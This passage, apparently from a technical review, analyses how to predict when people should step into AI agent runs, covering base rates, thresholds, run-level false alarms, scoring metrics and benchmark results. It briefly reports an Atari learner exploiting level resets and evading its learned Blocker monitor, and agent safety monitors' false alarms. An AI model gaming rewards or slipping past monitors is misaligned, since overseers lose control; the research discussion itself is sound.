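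The ROC curve does not show this problem. Recall is calculated only over steps where the human intervened, and the false-alarm rate only over steps where the human did not, so the curve stays the same when the proportion of the two changes. Andersen and colleagues note that a model can have a large area under the curve but very low precision when the event is rare.

Predictors may therefore look more precise on research data than they would be in everyday use. The base rate is about 13% in a benchmark used by *Why2Speak* (2026), which tests when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Precision can be modest even on test data. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of agent safety monitors' alarms were for safe runs, across four combinations of monitor and dataset. Unsafe runs are probably rarer in practice than in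 those datasets, which would make the share of false alarms higher.

A change in the base rate also makes the scores wrong. Elkan's correction takes the odds of an intervention (the probability that a step is one divided by the probability that it is not), multiplies them by the new base-rate odds, and divides by the old base-rate odds. A score of 0.5 when 14.7% of steps are interventions becomes about 0.055 when 1% are. The correction assumes that intervention steps and routine steps each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. Better agents probably violate that assumption, since they may stop making obvious mistakes before subtle ones.

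### False alarms over a whole run

Even a low false-alarm rate per step can interrupt many runs needlessly, because a run has many steps. If the rate is 4% per step and the errors are independent, 56% of runs with 20 routine steps will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.96^20). With 100 routine steps, 98% will. To keep the share of interrupted runs at 10% over 20 steps, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

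Misses add up in the same way. With a recall of 80% and three independent interventions in a run, the chance of catching all three is 0.8³, or 51%.

However, false alarms at different steps are probably not independent, because the predictor's input at each step is mostly the same history as at the step before. Zhao and colleagues, who train small models to monitor coding agents, found that 86.4% of their monitor's input was repeated where the history had not been shortened to fit. An unusual instruction that causes a false alarm at one step may well cause another at the next. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *E-valuator* that when a model scores an agent's progress, the scores within a run are generally not independent.

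If false alarms at different steps are dependent, their average number is still 0.8 per 20 routine steps, but the share of runs with at least one can change. That share could be as low as 4%, if the false alarms occurred at every step of the same few runs, or as high as 80%, if no run had more than one. If half the runs had a false-alarm rate of 1% and the other half 7%, about 47% of runs would contain a false alarm, compared with 56% under independence. A developer can check how far off the simple formula is by counting the affected runs in test data.

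A developer can also set the threshold for whole runs from the start. Sadhuka and colleagues define a false alarm as flagging a successful run at any step, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses an equivalent definition for safe text. A run is flagged exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the developer collects successful runs, records the highest score in each, and picks a threshold that only, say, 10% of these highest scores exceed, with a margin for the limited sample. Because the method uses only the highest score from each run, it works however the scores within a run depend on each other. It needs at least 29 successful runs to guarantee a 10% limit with 95% confidence, and future runs must resemble the ones collected.

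For intervention prediction, the natural equivalent would be to set the threshold using runs in which nobody needed to step in. That threshold is usually much higher than one chosen step by step, so the predictor misses more interventions.

### Why trained predictors fall silent

Developers usually train predictors to assign a high probability to the recorded label of each step. If the input contained no useful information, the best a predictor could do on Guo and colleagues' data would be to give every step the base rate, a 14.7% probability of intervention. With a threshold of 0.5, it would never flag a step. To raise a step's probability above 0.5, the evidence must be more than 5.8 times as likely at an intervention step as at a routine one (0.853/0.147). At a base rate of 1%, it must be more than 99 times as likely.

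A language model that picks the likelier of "ask the user" and "continue" has the same threshold of 0.5, although nobody set one. "Continue" is usually likelier, so the model usually doesn't ask. In the invented table, a threshold of 0.5 misses 69% of the interventions even though the scores are perfectly accurate.

A shortage of examples makes this worse. Guo and colleagues trained on 1,247 steps with about seven routine steps for every intervention, which leaves them roughly 160 interventions to learn from. Similar problems have appeared in other fields:

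- When all classes but one are rare, a standard method for simplifying decision trees often leaves a tree that always predicts the common class, as Elkan observed.
- On a set of mammography data, a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, slightly less than the 97.68% from always predicting the majority class. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, cite this as the reason that researchers on the problem turned to ROC curves.
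- In *Speak When You See It* (2026), a video assistant trained on very few examples of users' mistakes learned never to raise an alarm. Under the benchmark's official scoring, where an alarm can void a step, this gave it the highest accuracy on completed steps.
- Video assistants trained to offer help unprompted tended to stay silent even when a response was due, according to *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026). The paper suggests imbalanced training as the cause but does not test this.

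Developers can counteract the imbalance during training. *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos* (2025) trains on only a random fraction of the silent moments and draws a new sample for each pass through the data. *AURA* (2026) keeps all the silent moments but divides the weight of each by their total number. Reinforcement learning can apply the same equal weighting through its rewards.

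These methods have much the same effect as moving the threshold. Elkan proved that, for a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, multiplying the number of routine examples by t/(1 − t) has the effect of a threshold of t on the original data. Keeping one routine step in nine is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 0.1, and giving both kinds of step equal total weight is equivalent to setting the threshold at the base rate. A developer who balances the data this way implicitly uses the base rate to set how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, regardless of how bad each is for the user. This treats a miss as 5.8 times as bad as a false alarm at a base rate of 14.7%, and 99 times as bad at 1%.

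In *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*, a study of births in Colombia, adding artificial examples of low-weight births raised recall from 22% to 63% at a threshold of 0.5. It also raised the share of other births wrongly flagged as low-weight from 3% to 30%. The result looks like a large improvement if one reports only recall.

Resampling does not seem to produce a better curve, at least in medicine. Andersen and colleagues retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, after deleting common cases, duplicating rare ones or generating artificial ones. The area under the curve changed by −0.004 with deletion, −0.002 with duplication and −0.01 with artificial cases. The predicted probabilities became less accurate, which matters for anyone using the cost rule. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reached the same conclusion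 with simulated data and found that shifting the threshold achieved a similar balance between the two types of error.

Developers can correct the probabilities afterwards by fitting an adjustment on separate data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that one such adjustment restored the probabilities to about their original accuracy without changing the ranking of the examples. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which such corrections did not fully work.

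This evidence comes from models that predict from tables of numbers, and it may not fully apply to language models. When a large network is trained on a small dataset for few steps, the weight on rare examples could affect what it learns as well as how readily it flags interventions. But reweighting 160 interventions does not add new kinds of intervention to the training data, and it does not supply missing information, such as which brand of toothpaste someone likes.

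Developers can also choose a threshold for a language model if they can read its probabilities. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) bases the decision to interrupt on the probability of a single output token and generates the message separately. This raised its average score on the two decisions by 0.249, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with letting the model write its answer directly. The developer can then adjust how readily the assistant interrupts without retraining it.

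### When several agents share one person

The cost rule assumes a fixed penalty for each false alarm, but each question takes time that the person could have spent on another one. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In their model, several agents work on separate tasks for one person, and each lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase.

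In each period, an agent can either search existing records for information it needs or do work that doesn't depend on that information. It can also send the person a question and keep working while it waits. The person is available with probability a in each period and answers at most one question. Each unfinished task adds a delay penalty per period, and searches, questions and answers also carry penalties. The aim is to minimise the expected total penalty.

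Waiting costs are easiest to see when the agents have no other work left and only the person can supply the answers. If the person is available in a fraction a of periods, they are available once every 1/a periods on average. When two agents are waiting, the second therefore waits an extra 1/a periods on average. If the agent with the higher delay cost goes first, the added cost of sharing the person is the other agent's delay cost divided by a. With delay costs of 4 and 1 per period and a person who is available half the time, the added cost is 1/0.5 = 2.

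Each extra question therefore adds a larger delay penalty than the last. If every task has a delay penalty of 1 and the person is available half the time, one waiting task adds an expected penalty of 2. A second adds 4 because it waits behind the first, a third adds 6 and a fourth adds 8.

An agent that considers only its own task ignores the delay it causes to others. Wang and colleagues found that such an agent asks too often and searches too little. Their policy adds, for every pair of tasks, the cost of sharing the person. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking.

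Most of that saving comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking the person, since the policy that ignores other agents' delays did only about 1% worse on average in these small sets of tasks. The gap grew to 12% with 48 tasks. In a smaller test with real language-model agents and a scripted person, the gap was 11% when the person was rarely available and searching used a lot of resources, but the test covered only ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely. There was little or no gap when the person was always available.

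An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the answer may arrive while it is busy, so asking less is not always the best policy. The order in which the person should answer questions also depends on the whole set of tasks. Adding a third task can reverse the best order for the first two.

Agents in this model always know what information they lack, so none of their questions is a false alarm in the usual sense. The result still affects the threshold. Suppose again that an interruption takes one minute and an uncaught mistake wastes ten, which gives a threshold of 0.1. If answering also delays two other agents by two minutes each, the interruption takes five minutes in all and the threshold rises to 0.5. A predictor tuned for one agent would then interrupt too often.

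The model also holds only if the person answers every question correctly, however many they have already answered. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, testers blocked fewer of them as a session went on. If a person notices a flagged mistake only half the time, a flag prevents half as much harm on average, and the threshold in the one-minute example doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If the person catches only 17% of mistakes, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked early on, the threshold rises to 0.59. At the testers' later rate of 5%, no flag would be worth the minute it takes. But those testers were answering routine permission prompts, and people may be more attentive to a predictor that seldom interrupts them.

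## How is the trade-off measured?

Intervention recall and non-intervention accuracy describe how a predictor performs at one threshold. One predictor may have higher recall while another has higher non-intervention accuracy, so researchers who want to rank them combine the two kinds of error into one score. Any such score weights misses against false alarms, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately.

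### Scores at one threshold

In the 20-step run from the first section, the predictor flagged 4 steps and caught 2 of the 3 interventions. That left 1 miss, 2 false alarms and 15 correct silences. Besides step accuracy, three common scores combine these counts:

- F1 for intervention steps = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two.
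- F1 for routine steps = 2 × correct silences / (2 × correct silences + misses + false alarms).
- Youden's J, named after the statistician William Youden, = intervention recall + non-intervention accuracy − 1.

| | Example predictor | Never flags | Flags every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| F1, intervention steps | 0.57 | 0 | 0.26 |
| F1, routine steps | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0 |
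| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

Each hit adds one correct step compared with never flagging, and each false alarm removes one. A predictor therefore has higher step accuracy than never flagging only if more than half of its flags are right. In the example, exactly half are right, so the two tie.

A silent predictor, one that never predicts a takeover, also scores well on F1 for routine steps, here slightly higher than the useful predictor. Some papers report macro F1, the plain average of the two F1 scores. The silent predictor's macro F1 is 0.46, which could be mistaken for a mediocre predictor's score.

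Never flagging a step scores zero on F1 for intervention steps, but this F1 ignores correct silences. If the run had 200 more routine steps and the predictor stayed silent on all of them, non-intervention accuracy would rise from 88% to 99% while F1 stayed at 0.57. Flagging every step scores 2b/(1 + b), where b is the base rate. That is 0.26 in the example and 0.02 at a base rate of 1%, so an F1 of 0.25 may be worthless on one dataset and impressive on another. In the test data of Guo and colleagues, flagging every step scores 0.257, higher than two of the three commercial models in their main comparison.

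Youden's J, which is recall plus non-intervention accuracy minus 1, is zero for any predictor that ignores its input. For example, flagging 30% of steps at random gives a recall of 30% and a non-intervention accuracy of 70%, so J is zero. The main drawback of J is that it doesn't change with the base rate. The previous section's predictor, with 80% recall and 90% non-intervention accuracy, has a J of 0.7 even when only 1% of steps are interventions and its precision is just 7%.

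These measures can also disagree about where to set the threshold. The previous section's invented predictor gave 1,000 steps one of five scores, and 150 of the steps were interventions:

| Flag this score and above | Step accuracy | F1, intervention steps | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

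Step accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.92, F1 at 0.45 and J at 0.20. The predictor is the same in every row, so these thresholds differ only because the metrics weight misses differently. Step accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally. J counts a miss as 5.7 times as bad, because there are 5.7 routine steps for every intervention. F1 falls in between. With accurate scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest attainable F1. Here that threshold is about 0.30, which corresponds to a miss being 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Any of these ratios would match a particular user's weighting of the two errors only by coincidence.

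### Curves and costs

If a developer knows how many false alarms users will tolerate, the simplest comparison is recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. The invented predictor reaches 61% recall at a 10% limit and 81% at a 25% limit. Researchers can make a predictor look better by choosing the limit after seeing the results or by tuning the threshold on the test data. The measure also needs many routine steps. In the 20-step run, each false alarm adds 5.9 percentage points to the rate, so a 5% limit allows none. Guo and colleagues' test set has 251 steps, about 214 of them routine, so a 1% limit would allow two false alarms.

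A precision-recall curve shows every threshold at once, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical one. Researchers usually summarise the area under it as average precision:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Here Rₖ and Pₖ are recall and precision at the k-th threshold, starting from the strictest, and R₀ is zero. Each precision is weighted by the recall gained at that threshold. The result is 0.59 for the invented predictor, while random scores would give roughly the base rate, 0.15.

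Unlike the area under the ROC curve, average precision depends on how common interventions are. If the base rate fell to 1% and the predictor separated interventions from routine steps as well as before, average precision would fall from 0.59 to 0.16. Removing routine steps from the test set therefore raises average precision without improving the predictor, and figures from datasets with different base rates are not comparable. Both measures also include thresholds that no developer would use, so a predictor can score higher on either one and still be worse at the threshold a developer chooses.

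Expected cost makes the exchange rate explicit:

cost per step = (c_miss × misses + c_FA × false alarms) / all steps

If a miss has a weight of 9 and a false alarm a weight of 1, the example predictor's errors total 11 over the 20 steps, compared with 27 for never flagging and 17 for flagging every step. A researcher could pick the ratio that suits the predictor, so it is more informative to report the range of ratios over which the predictor beats both of these trivial policies. In the example, it does so whenever a miss is between 1 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the user would be better off with no flags, and above it with a flag at every step.

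### The Perfect Timing Score

All the measures so far treat a flag one step early as a plain false alarm, no different from a flag ten steps early. Guo and colleagues wanted a score that takes timing into account and introduced the Perfect Timing Score. For an intervention at a given step, the formula is:

PTS = σ(I_correct − Σ α·d²) / σ(1)

I_correct is 1 if the predictor flags the exact step where the human intervenes and 0 if not. The sum covers the false alarms before that step, d is the number of steps between each one and the intervention, and α is 0.2. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by σ(1), about 0.73, makes the best possible score 1.

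| What the predictor does | Value inside σ | PTS by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only the intervention step | 1 | 1.00 |
| Also raises a false alarm one step earlier | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Also raises a false alarm two steps earlier | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Also raises a false alarm three steps earlier | −0.8 | 0.42 |
| Also raises a false alarm five steps earlier | −4 | 0.02 |
| Misses the intervention and raises no flag | 0 | 0.68 |

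Squaring the distance is reasonable if an early flag is meant for the same intervention, because a flag two steps early is then nearly right. It is harder to justify if the flag is an unrelated false alarm. The user answers one needless question either way, yet the score drops from 0.94 when the false alarm comes one step before the intervention to 0.02 when it comes five steps before. In a long agent run, a single early false alarm can cancel the credit for an intervention that the predictor catches perfectly.

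The last row of the table conflicts with the published results. A predictor that never flags anything should score 0.68 by the printed formula, more than double the 0.303 of the best model in the paper, but Guo and colleagues report a score of 0.000 for it. Their scoring must include a rule that the formula omits, and neither the paper nor the project page states it.

A missed intervention can apparently score above 0, because the untrained version of LLaVA, one of the open models they test, catches no interventions and still gets 0.017. Their best model catches 21.6% of interventions and gets 0.303, which would be impossible if misses scored 0 and the score were an average over interventions. The score may be 0 only when the predictor has raised no flag up to and including the intervention step, but this is a guess. If it is right, a predictor that is going to miss an intervention can raise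 its score with a false alarm just before it.

The formula is also ambiguous for runs with several interventions. Suppose the three interventions in the 20-step run come at steps 6, 12 and 18, and the predictor flags steps 4, 6, 12 and 15. Taken literally, the formula counts every false alarm against all later interventions, so the one at step 4 also sharply lowers the score for step 12. The average over the three interventions is then 0.25. If only false alarms since the previous intervention count, the average is 0.65.

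False alarms after the last intervention do not affect the result of the printed formula. False alarms in runs without any intervention do not affect it either, because there is no step from which to measure the distance. Yet an interruption is most clearly a waste of time in runs where the user never needed to step in.

Guo and colleagues tested how much the choice of α matters. Scores fell as α increased, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same between 0.1 and 0.5. The ranking therefore depends little on their choice of 0.2, though it may not match how a user would rank the predictors. Two models have similar PTS scores, 0.293 and 0.303, but one stays silent on 74% of routine steps and the other on 96%. The PTS doesn't show that the first would interrupt its user far more often.

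### Near misses in customer service

Researchers working on customer-service chatbots had already tried to give credit for near misses. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise when a chatbot should hand the conversation to a person. They collected 7,500 conversations from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Experts labelled each message as normal or as a reason for a handoff, such as a request for a human, an unsatisfactory answer, an annoyed customer or repetition. About 19% of messages received the handoff label.

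F1 seemed too rigid to Liu and colleagues, because a slightly early handoff is often acceptable. It also gives no credit for correctly leaving a whole conversation to the chatbot. Their alternative, Golden Transfer within Tolerance, scores each conversation as follows:

- If the conversation needs no handoff and the model flags none, the score is 1.
- If it needs a handoff and the model flags none, or needs none and the model flags one, the score is 0.
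- Otherwise, each flag gets exp(−Δ²/2T²), where Δ is its distance in messages from the closest true handoff and T is the tolerance. The conversation's score is the average over all flags.

A flag in the right place scores 1. A flag one message early scores 0.61 with a tolerance of 1, 0.88 with a tolerance of 2 and 0.95 with a tolerance of 3. If that were the only flag, F1 would be 0.

The full formula also has a setting, λ, for treating early and late flags differently. It divides the exponent by 1 + λ for early flags and by 1 − λ for late ones. With λ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 1, a flag one message early gets 0.72 and a flag one message late gets 0.37. A company with impatient customers might want a positive λ, while one with too few staff might prefer a negative one. On one of the two datasets, Liu and colleagues found that changing λ reversed the ranking of two baseline models, with one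 scoring higher at −0.5 or below and the other at −0.25 or above. They used λ = 0 for their main results, as did a follow-up paper, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021).

A serious flaw in the measure is that it averages over the flags a model raises, so missed handoffs don't lower the score once there is at least one flag. In the 20-step run with interventions at steps 6, 12 and 18, a predictor that flagged only step 6 would score a perfect 1 despite missing the other two. The formula therefore doesn't achieve coverage of all handoffs, which Liu and colleagues present as one of the measure's aims.

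A wide tolerance also rewards indiscriminate flagging. In the same run, the predictor that flags steps 4, 6, 12 and 15 scores 0.54 with a tolerance of 1, while flagging every step scores 0.37. With a tolerance of 3, the scores are 0.85 and 0.80, because most steps in a short run are within three steps of an intervention and so most flags count as correct wherever they are placed.

A chatbot that hands over one message late has given the customer one more unhelpful reply, but a web agent that asks for help one step late may already have placed the order. For agents, lateness therefore needs a firm limit, such as the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm, which Gu and colleagues mark in their data. Some tolerance for early flags is easier to defend, particularly when the labels come from people who noticed a problem a step or two after it became visible.

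### Counting questions instead of steps

The measures above need a label for every step. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, avoid this by counting questions. They took 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half of them software engineering and half writing SQL database queries, and removed some of the information an agent would need or made it unclear. Each task has three to five of these gaps, which they call blockers. For example, a query may ask for "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing a necessary value, 36% have several valid readings, and 22% involve two instructions that contradict each other.

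The agent can put questions to a simulated person. A language model compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the missing information, and otherwise it receives a fixed reply that the question is irrelevant. The score has three parts:

- Question precision = relevant questions / all questions asked.
- Blocker recall = blockers addressed / all blockers.
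- Ask-F1 = the harmonic mean of the two.

An agent that addresses 4 of 5 blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

Most blockers become visible only once the agent starts working. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of the SQL tasks but no access to the database, its blocker recall was 11%, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. To check that agents could not guess their way past the blockers, they required reference models to fail each task at least 95% of the time when the models could not ask questions.

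The tests covered four models that were current in early 2026. A task counts as solved here if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| | SQL: recall | SQL: precision | SQL: Ask-F1 | SQL: tasks solved | Software: Ask-F1 | Software: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 22% | 5% | 33% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 32% | 17% | 36% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 45% | 35% | 41% | 5% |
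| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 58% | 39% | 30% | 9% |

When given all the information in advance, the same models solved 86% to 91% of the SQL tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from not obtaining the information. The two parts of Ask-F1 also distinguish models that ask too little from models that ask many unhelpful questions. On SQL tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per task and missed most of the blockers, while Gemini asked 6.6 and wasted nearly two thirds of them.

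Ask-F1 doesn't always predict success. On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four but solved the most tasks, though only about 14 of 150. An agent usually has to resolve every blocker to solve a task, so one that finds half the blockers in each task can still solve no tasks.

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved, but they are not directly comparable with the paper's, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard while the paper reports 24% for both kinds of task combined. Since guessing rarely works on these tasks, the newer models must be resolving far more blockers. The leaderboard doesn't show how many needless questions they ask, which is the other half of the trade-off.

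One weakness of Ask-F1 is that the formula, as printed, counts a relevant question again each time the agent repeats it. An agent that asks four questions, two of them relevant, and addresses two of three blockers has an Ask-F1 of 0.57. If it asks each of the two relevant questions two more times, its score rises to 0.71, and the person has to answer twice as many questions. Trinh and colleagues seem to have noticed this problem when training a model, because their training reward deducts points for duplicates.

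The timing of a question has no effect on the score either, so a question asked after hours of work on a wrong assumption counts as much as one asked at the start. Since every task contains blockers, the benchmark never tests whether an agent can finish a well-specified task without asking anything. An agent trained only on such tasks could learn that there is always something to ask.

Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, reports two rates instead of one combined score. The 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, include hidden facts that change the best plan and similarly worded facts that do not. Four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. The gap between an agent's two rates works like Youden's J. A gap of zero means the agent cannot tell useful information from irrelevant detail, and these agents' gaps were not far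 above zero.

Zhou also compared simulated people with real ones. In 79 sessions with 19 participants, when an agent proposed a wrong plan, the participants' replies omitted the correcting fact 43% of the time. A simulated user not adjusted to match human behaviour omitted it 7% of the time. The simulated person in HiL-Bench gives the exact answer whenever the agent asks the right question, so an agent with a high score there may still struggle to get the information it needs from a busy colleague.

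### Scoring steps or runs

Most published scores pool the steps of all runs, which gives long runs more weight. Suppose a test set has nine short runs with one intervention each and one long run with 11. A predictor that catches all nine interventions in the short runs and none in the long one has a pooled recall of 9/20, or 45%. If the researcher calculates recall for each run and then averages, the result is 90%. The pooled figure is the share of all interventions caught, while averaging gives each run equal weight, so researchers need to state which they report.

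False-alarm rates per step are even easier to misread, because false alarms add up over a run. The best fine-tuned model of Guo and colleagues raises a false alarm on 3.7% of routine steps. If these errors were independent, the model would interrupt 23% of runs with 7 routine steps, about the length of the runs in CowCorpus, and 85% of runs with 50. A paper should therefore also report the share of intervention-free runs with at least one false alarm.

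Run-level recall is easier to game. If any flag in a run that needed an intervention counts as a hit, the 20-step predictor gets perfect recall for its run, despite one miss and two false alarms. A predictor that flags only step 1 does too. Run-level recall therefore needs a timing condition, such as requiring a flag at or shortly before the step where the user had to act.

Neither approach fully accounts for what happens after a flag. Researchers normally score predictors on recorded runs, which stay the same whether or not the predictor raises a flag. In actual use, the agent would stop at the first flag, and the user's answer might change the rest of the run, including whether anyone needs to step in later. Scores for the first flag in each run are therefore more trustworthy than scores for later ones.

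### What a report should contain

The four counts are the most useful thing a paper can publish: hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. Readers can use them to calculate the base rate, both class rates and every single-threshold score above, and to apply their own cost ratio. The counts also show when a score is based on little evidence. In the test set of Guo and colleagues, an intervention recall of 22% means that 8 of the 37 interventions were predicted, which is compatible with a true recall of about 11% to 37%. That range assumes that the steps are independent, and steps from the same run usually aren't.

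Guo and colleagues publish precision and recall for both classes, which is enough to reconstruct most of the counts. The paper gives the untrained LLaVA model a step accuracy of 18.3%, but a model card from the CowCorpus team gives it 85.7%. The paper's figures are consistent only if the model answered "continue" on 54 of the 251 steps and, on at least 29 of the 37 interventions, gave neither permitted answer. The model card probably counts these unusable answers as silence. Counting them either way is defensible, but the choice changes the score by 67 percentage points, so a paper should state which it made.

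Every score should be reported with trivial baselines, because the minimum score to beat, set by never flagging or always flagging, differs by measure and dataset. Guo and colleagues include both. A third baseline, which flags at random as often as the predictor does, shows whether the predictor's timing is better than chance. Flagging 4 of the 20 steps at random would catch 0.6 interventions on average, while the example predictor catches 2.

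A single recall and false-alarm rate for each predictor can't show whether one is better than another or just interrupts more readily. Predictor A might have 60% recall with 5% false alarms, and predictor B 80% recall with 20% false alarms. If B's threshold were adjusted to give 5% false alarms, its recall could be lower than, equal to or higher than A's. Comparing them requires a curve of recall against false-alarm rate across thresholds. For language models that answer "ask" or "continue", developers can draw this curve by varying the threshold on the probabilities of the two answers.

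## Does training on records of people stepping in catch more interventions?

The most direct way to build an intervention predictor is to train a model on records of when people stepped in. This training can improve the predictor without raising its recall, the share of interventions it catches, because a model that used to ask for help at nearly every step may mainly learn to ask less often.

### An overseer for Atari games

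Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a model of this kind to watch over a program that was learning Atari games by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn points. Such a program normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, but the researchers wanted this one to learn without ever making certain mistakes, which they called catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

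Two of the paper's authors acted as overseers. For 4.5 hours per game, an overseer watched every frame at reduced speed and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The system stored each screen image, the proposed action, and whether the overseer had blocked it. A small image-recognition network, the Blocker, then learned to predict the blocks and took over from the overseer for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

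Saunders and colleagues wanted the Blocker to miss nothing. They started with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker would also stop many harmless actions, and raised it until the program could learn the game. They could tolerate false alarms because a needless block only swapped one move for another and took up nobody's time.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from about 5,000 to about 100 per million frames.

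An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. The program could repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second, by dying at the right moment. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The screen looked unusual with the player there, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to prevent these deaths, and deaths became almost as common as without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained Blocker let through one-twentieth as many deaths.

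An agent that has finished learning doesn't search like this for behavior its monitor misses. But its errors change whenever the developer switches to a new model, and a predictor trained on the old errors may miss the new ones.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how long a person has to watch:

watching time = time per step × steps per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per step × 166 steps per example × 120 examples). Once the program had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 steps, so collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days. Intervention records have the same problem today, because a better agent gives people fewer reasons to step in and each example takes longer to collect.

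Later work in robotics mostly left the timing to people. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several of the systems from this work. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over from the robot, while ThriftyDAgger uses measures of how unfamiliar and how risky the situation is. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a penalty for the robot. In *UniIntervene++*'s own system, a second agent decides when to intervene, learning to do so while the robot learns its task, and a person serves only as a backup.

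### Training on CowCorpus

Guo and colleagues applied the idea to web agents. Their predictor takes the run's history, the current page and the proposed action, and outputs one of two fixed tokens, meaning "ask the user" or "let the agent continue". They trained two open models, Gemma (27 billion parameters) and LLaVA (8 billion), by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make the recorded answer more likely.

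The training set has 1,247 steps, about 160 of them interventions. The Pong Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes, but these were all the same kind of event in the same part of the screen. The interventions in CowCorpus include loops, captchas, overlooked price limits and preferences the user never stated.

No run appears in both the training set and the 251-step test set. However, all 20 participants did the ten shared tasks, and Guo and colleagues do not mention splitting the data by person or task. The predictor may therefore have been trained on other runs by the same people or of the same tasks, and it could do worse with new people.

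The training and test data also exclude the hands-off group. Every flag is a false alarm for these users, but a deployed predictor would have to handle them too. The training and test sets contain 1,498 steps, or 55% of the 2,748 agent steps in the corpus. If all the omitted steps are routine, interventions make up about 7% of steps in the whole corpus, compared with 14.7% in the test set. At that base rate, the precision of fine-tuned Gemma would fall from 50% to about 31% if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

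### Fewer questions, better aimed

In their appendix, Guo and colleagues write that fine-tuning significantly improved intervention recall compared with the untrained models and the commercial ones. The test set has 37 intervention steps and 214 routine steps, so readers can work out the counts of correct and incorrect predictions from the reported precision and recall. Unless the table notes otherwise, the models received no worked examples and did not reason before answering.

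| Model | Interventions caught | False alarms | Precision | Catches expected from as many random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 8 | 8 | 50% | 2.4 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 8 | 9 | 47% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 18% | 6.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 18% | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 22% | 14.0 |
| Gemma, untrained | 34 | 187 | 15% | 32.6 |

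The statement about recall is wrong for Gemma, whose recall fell from 92% to 22%. It doesn't hold for the commercial models either. Guo and colleagues tested them in ten combinations of model and prompt. Seven had higher recall than the fine-tuned models, one had the same, and two had lower.

LLaVA's recall rose from zero to 22% after fine-tuning, partly because it learned to answer in the required format. Before fine-tuning, it often gave neither permitted answer. The fine-tuned version still seems to have given unusable answers on about nine steps, because its published figures don't add up otherwise.

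Fine-tuning improved Gemma's precision. Untrained Gemma asked at 221 of the 251 steps. Fine-tuned Gemma asked at 16, and the user had stepped in at eight of those. Training must have taught it more than to ask less often, because a random 16 of untrained Gemma's questions would have caught only 2.5 interventions on average. A predictor that asked at 16 random steps would catch eight or more only about once in 1,000 tries.

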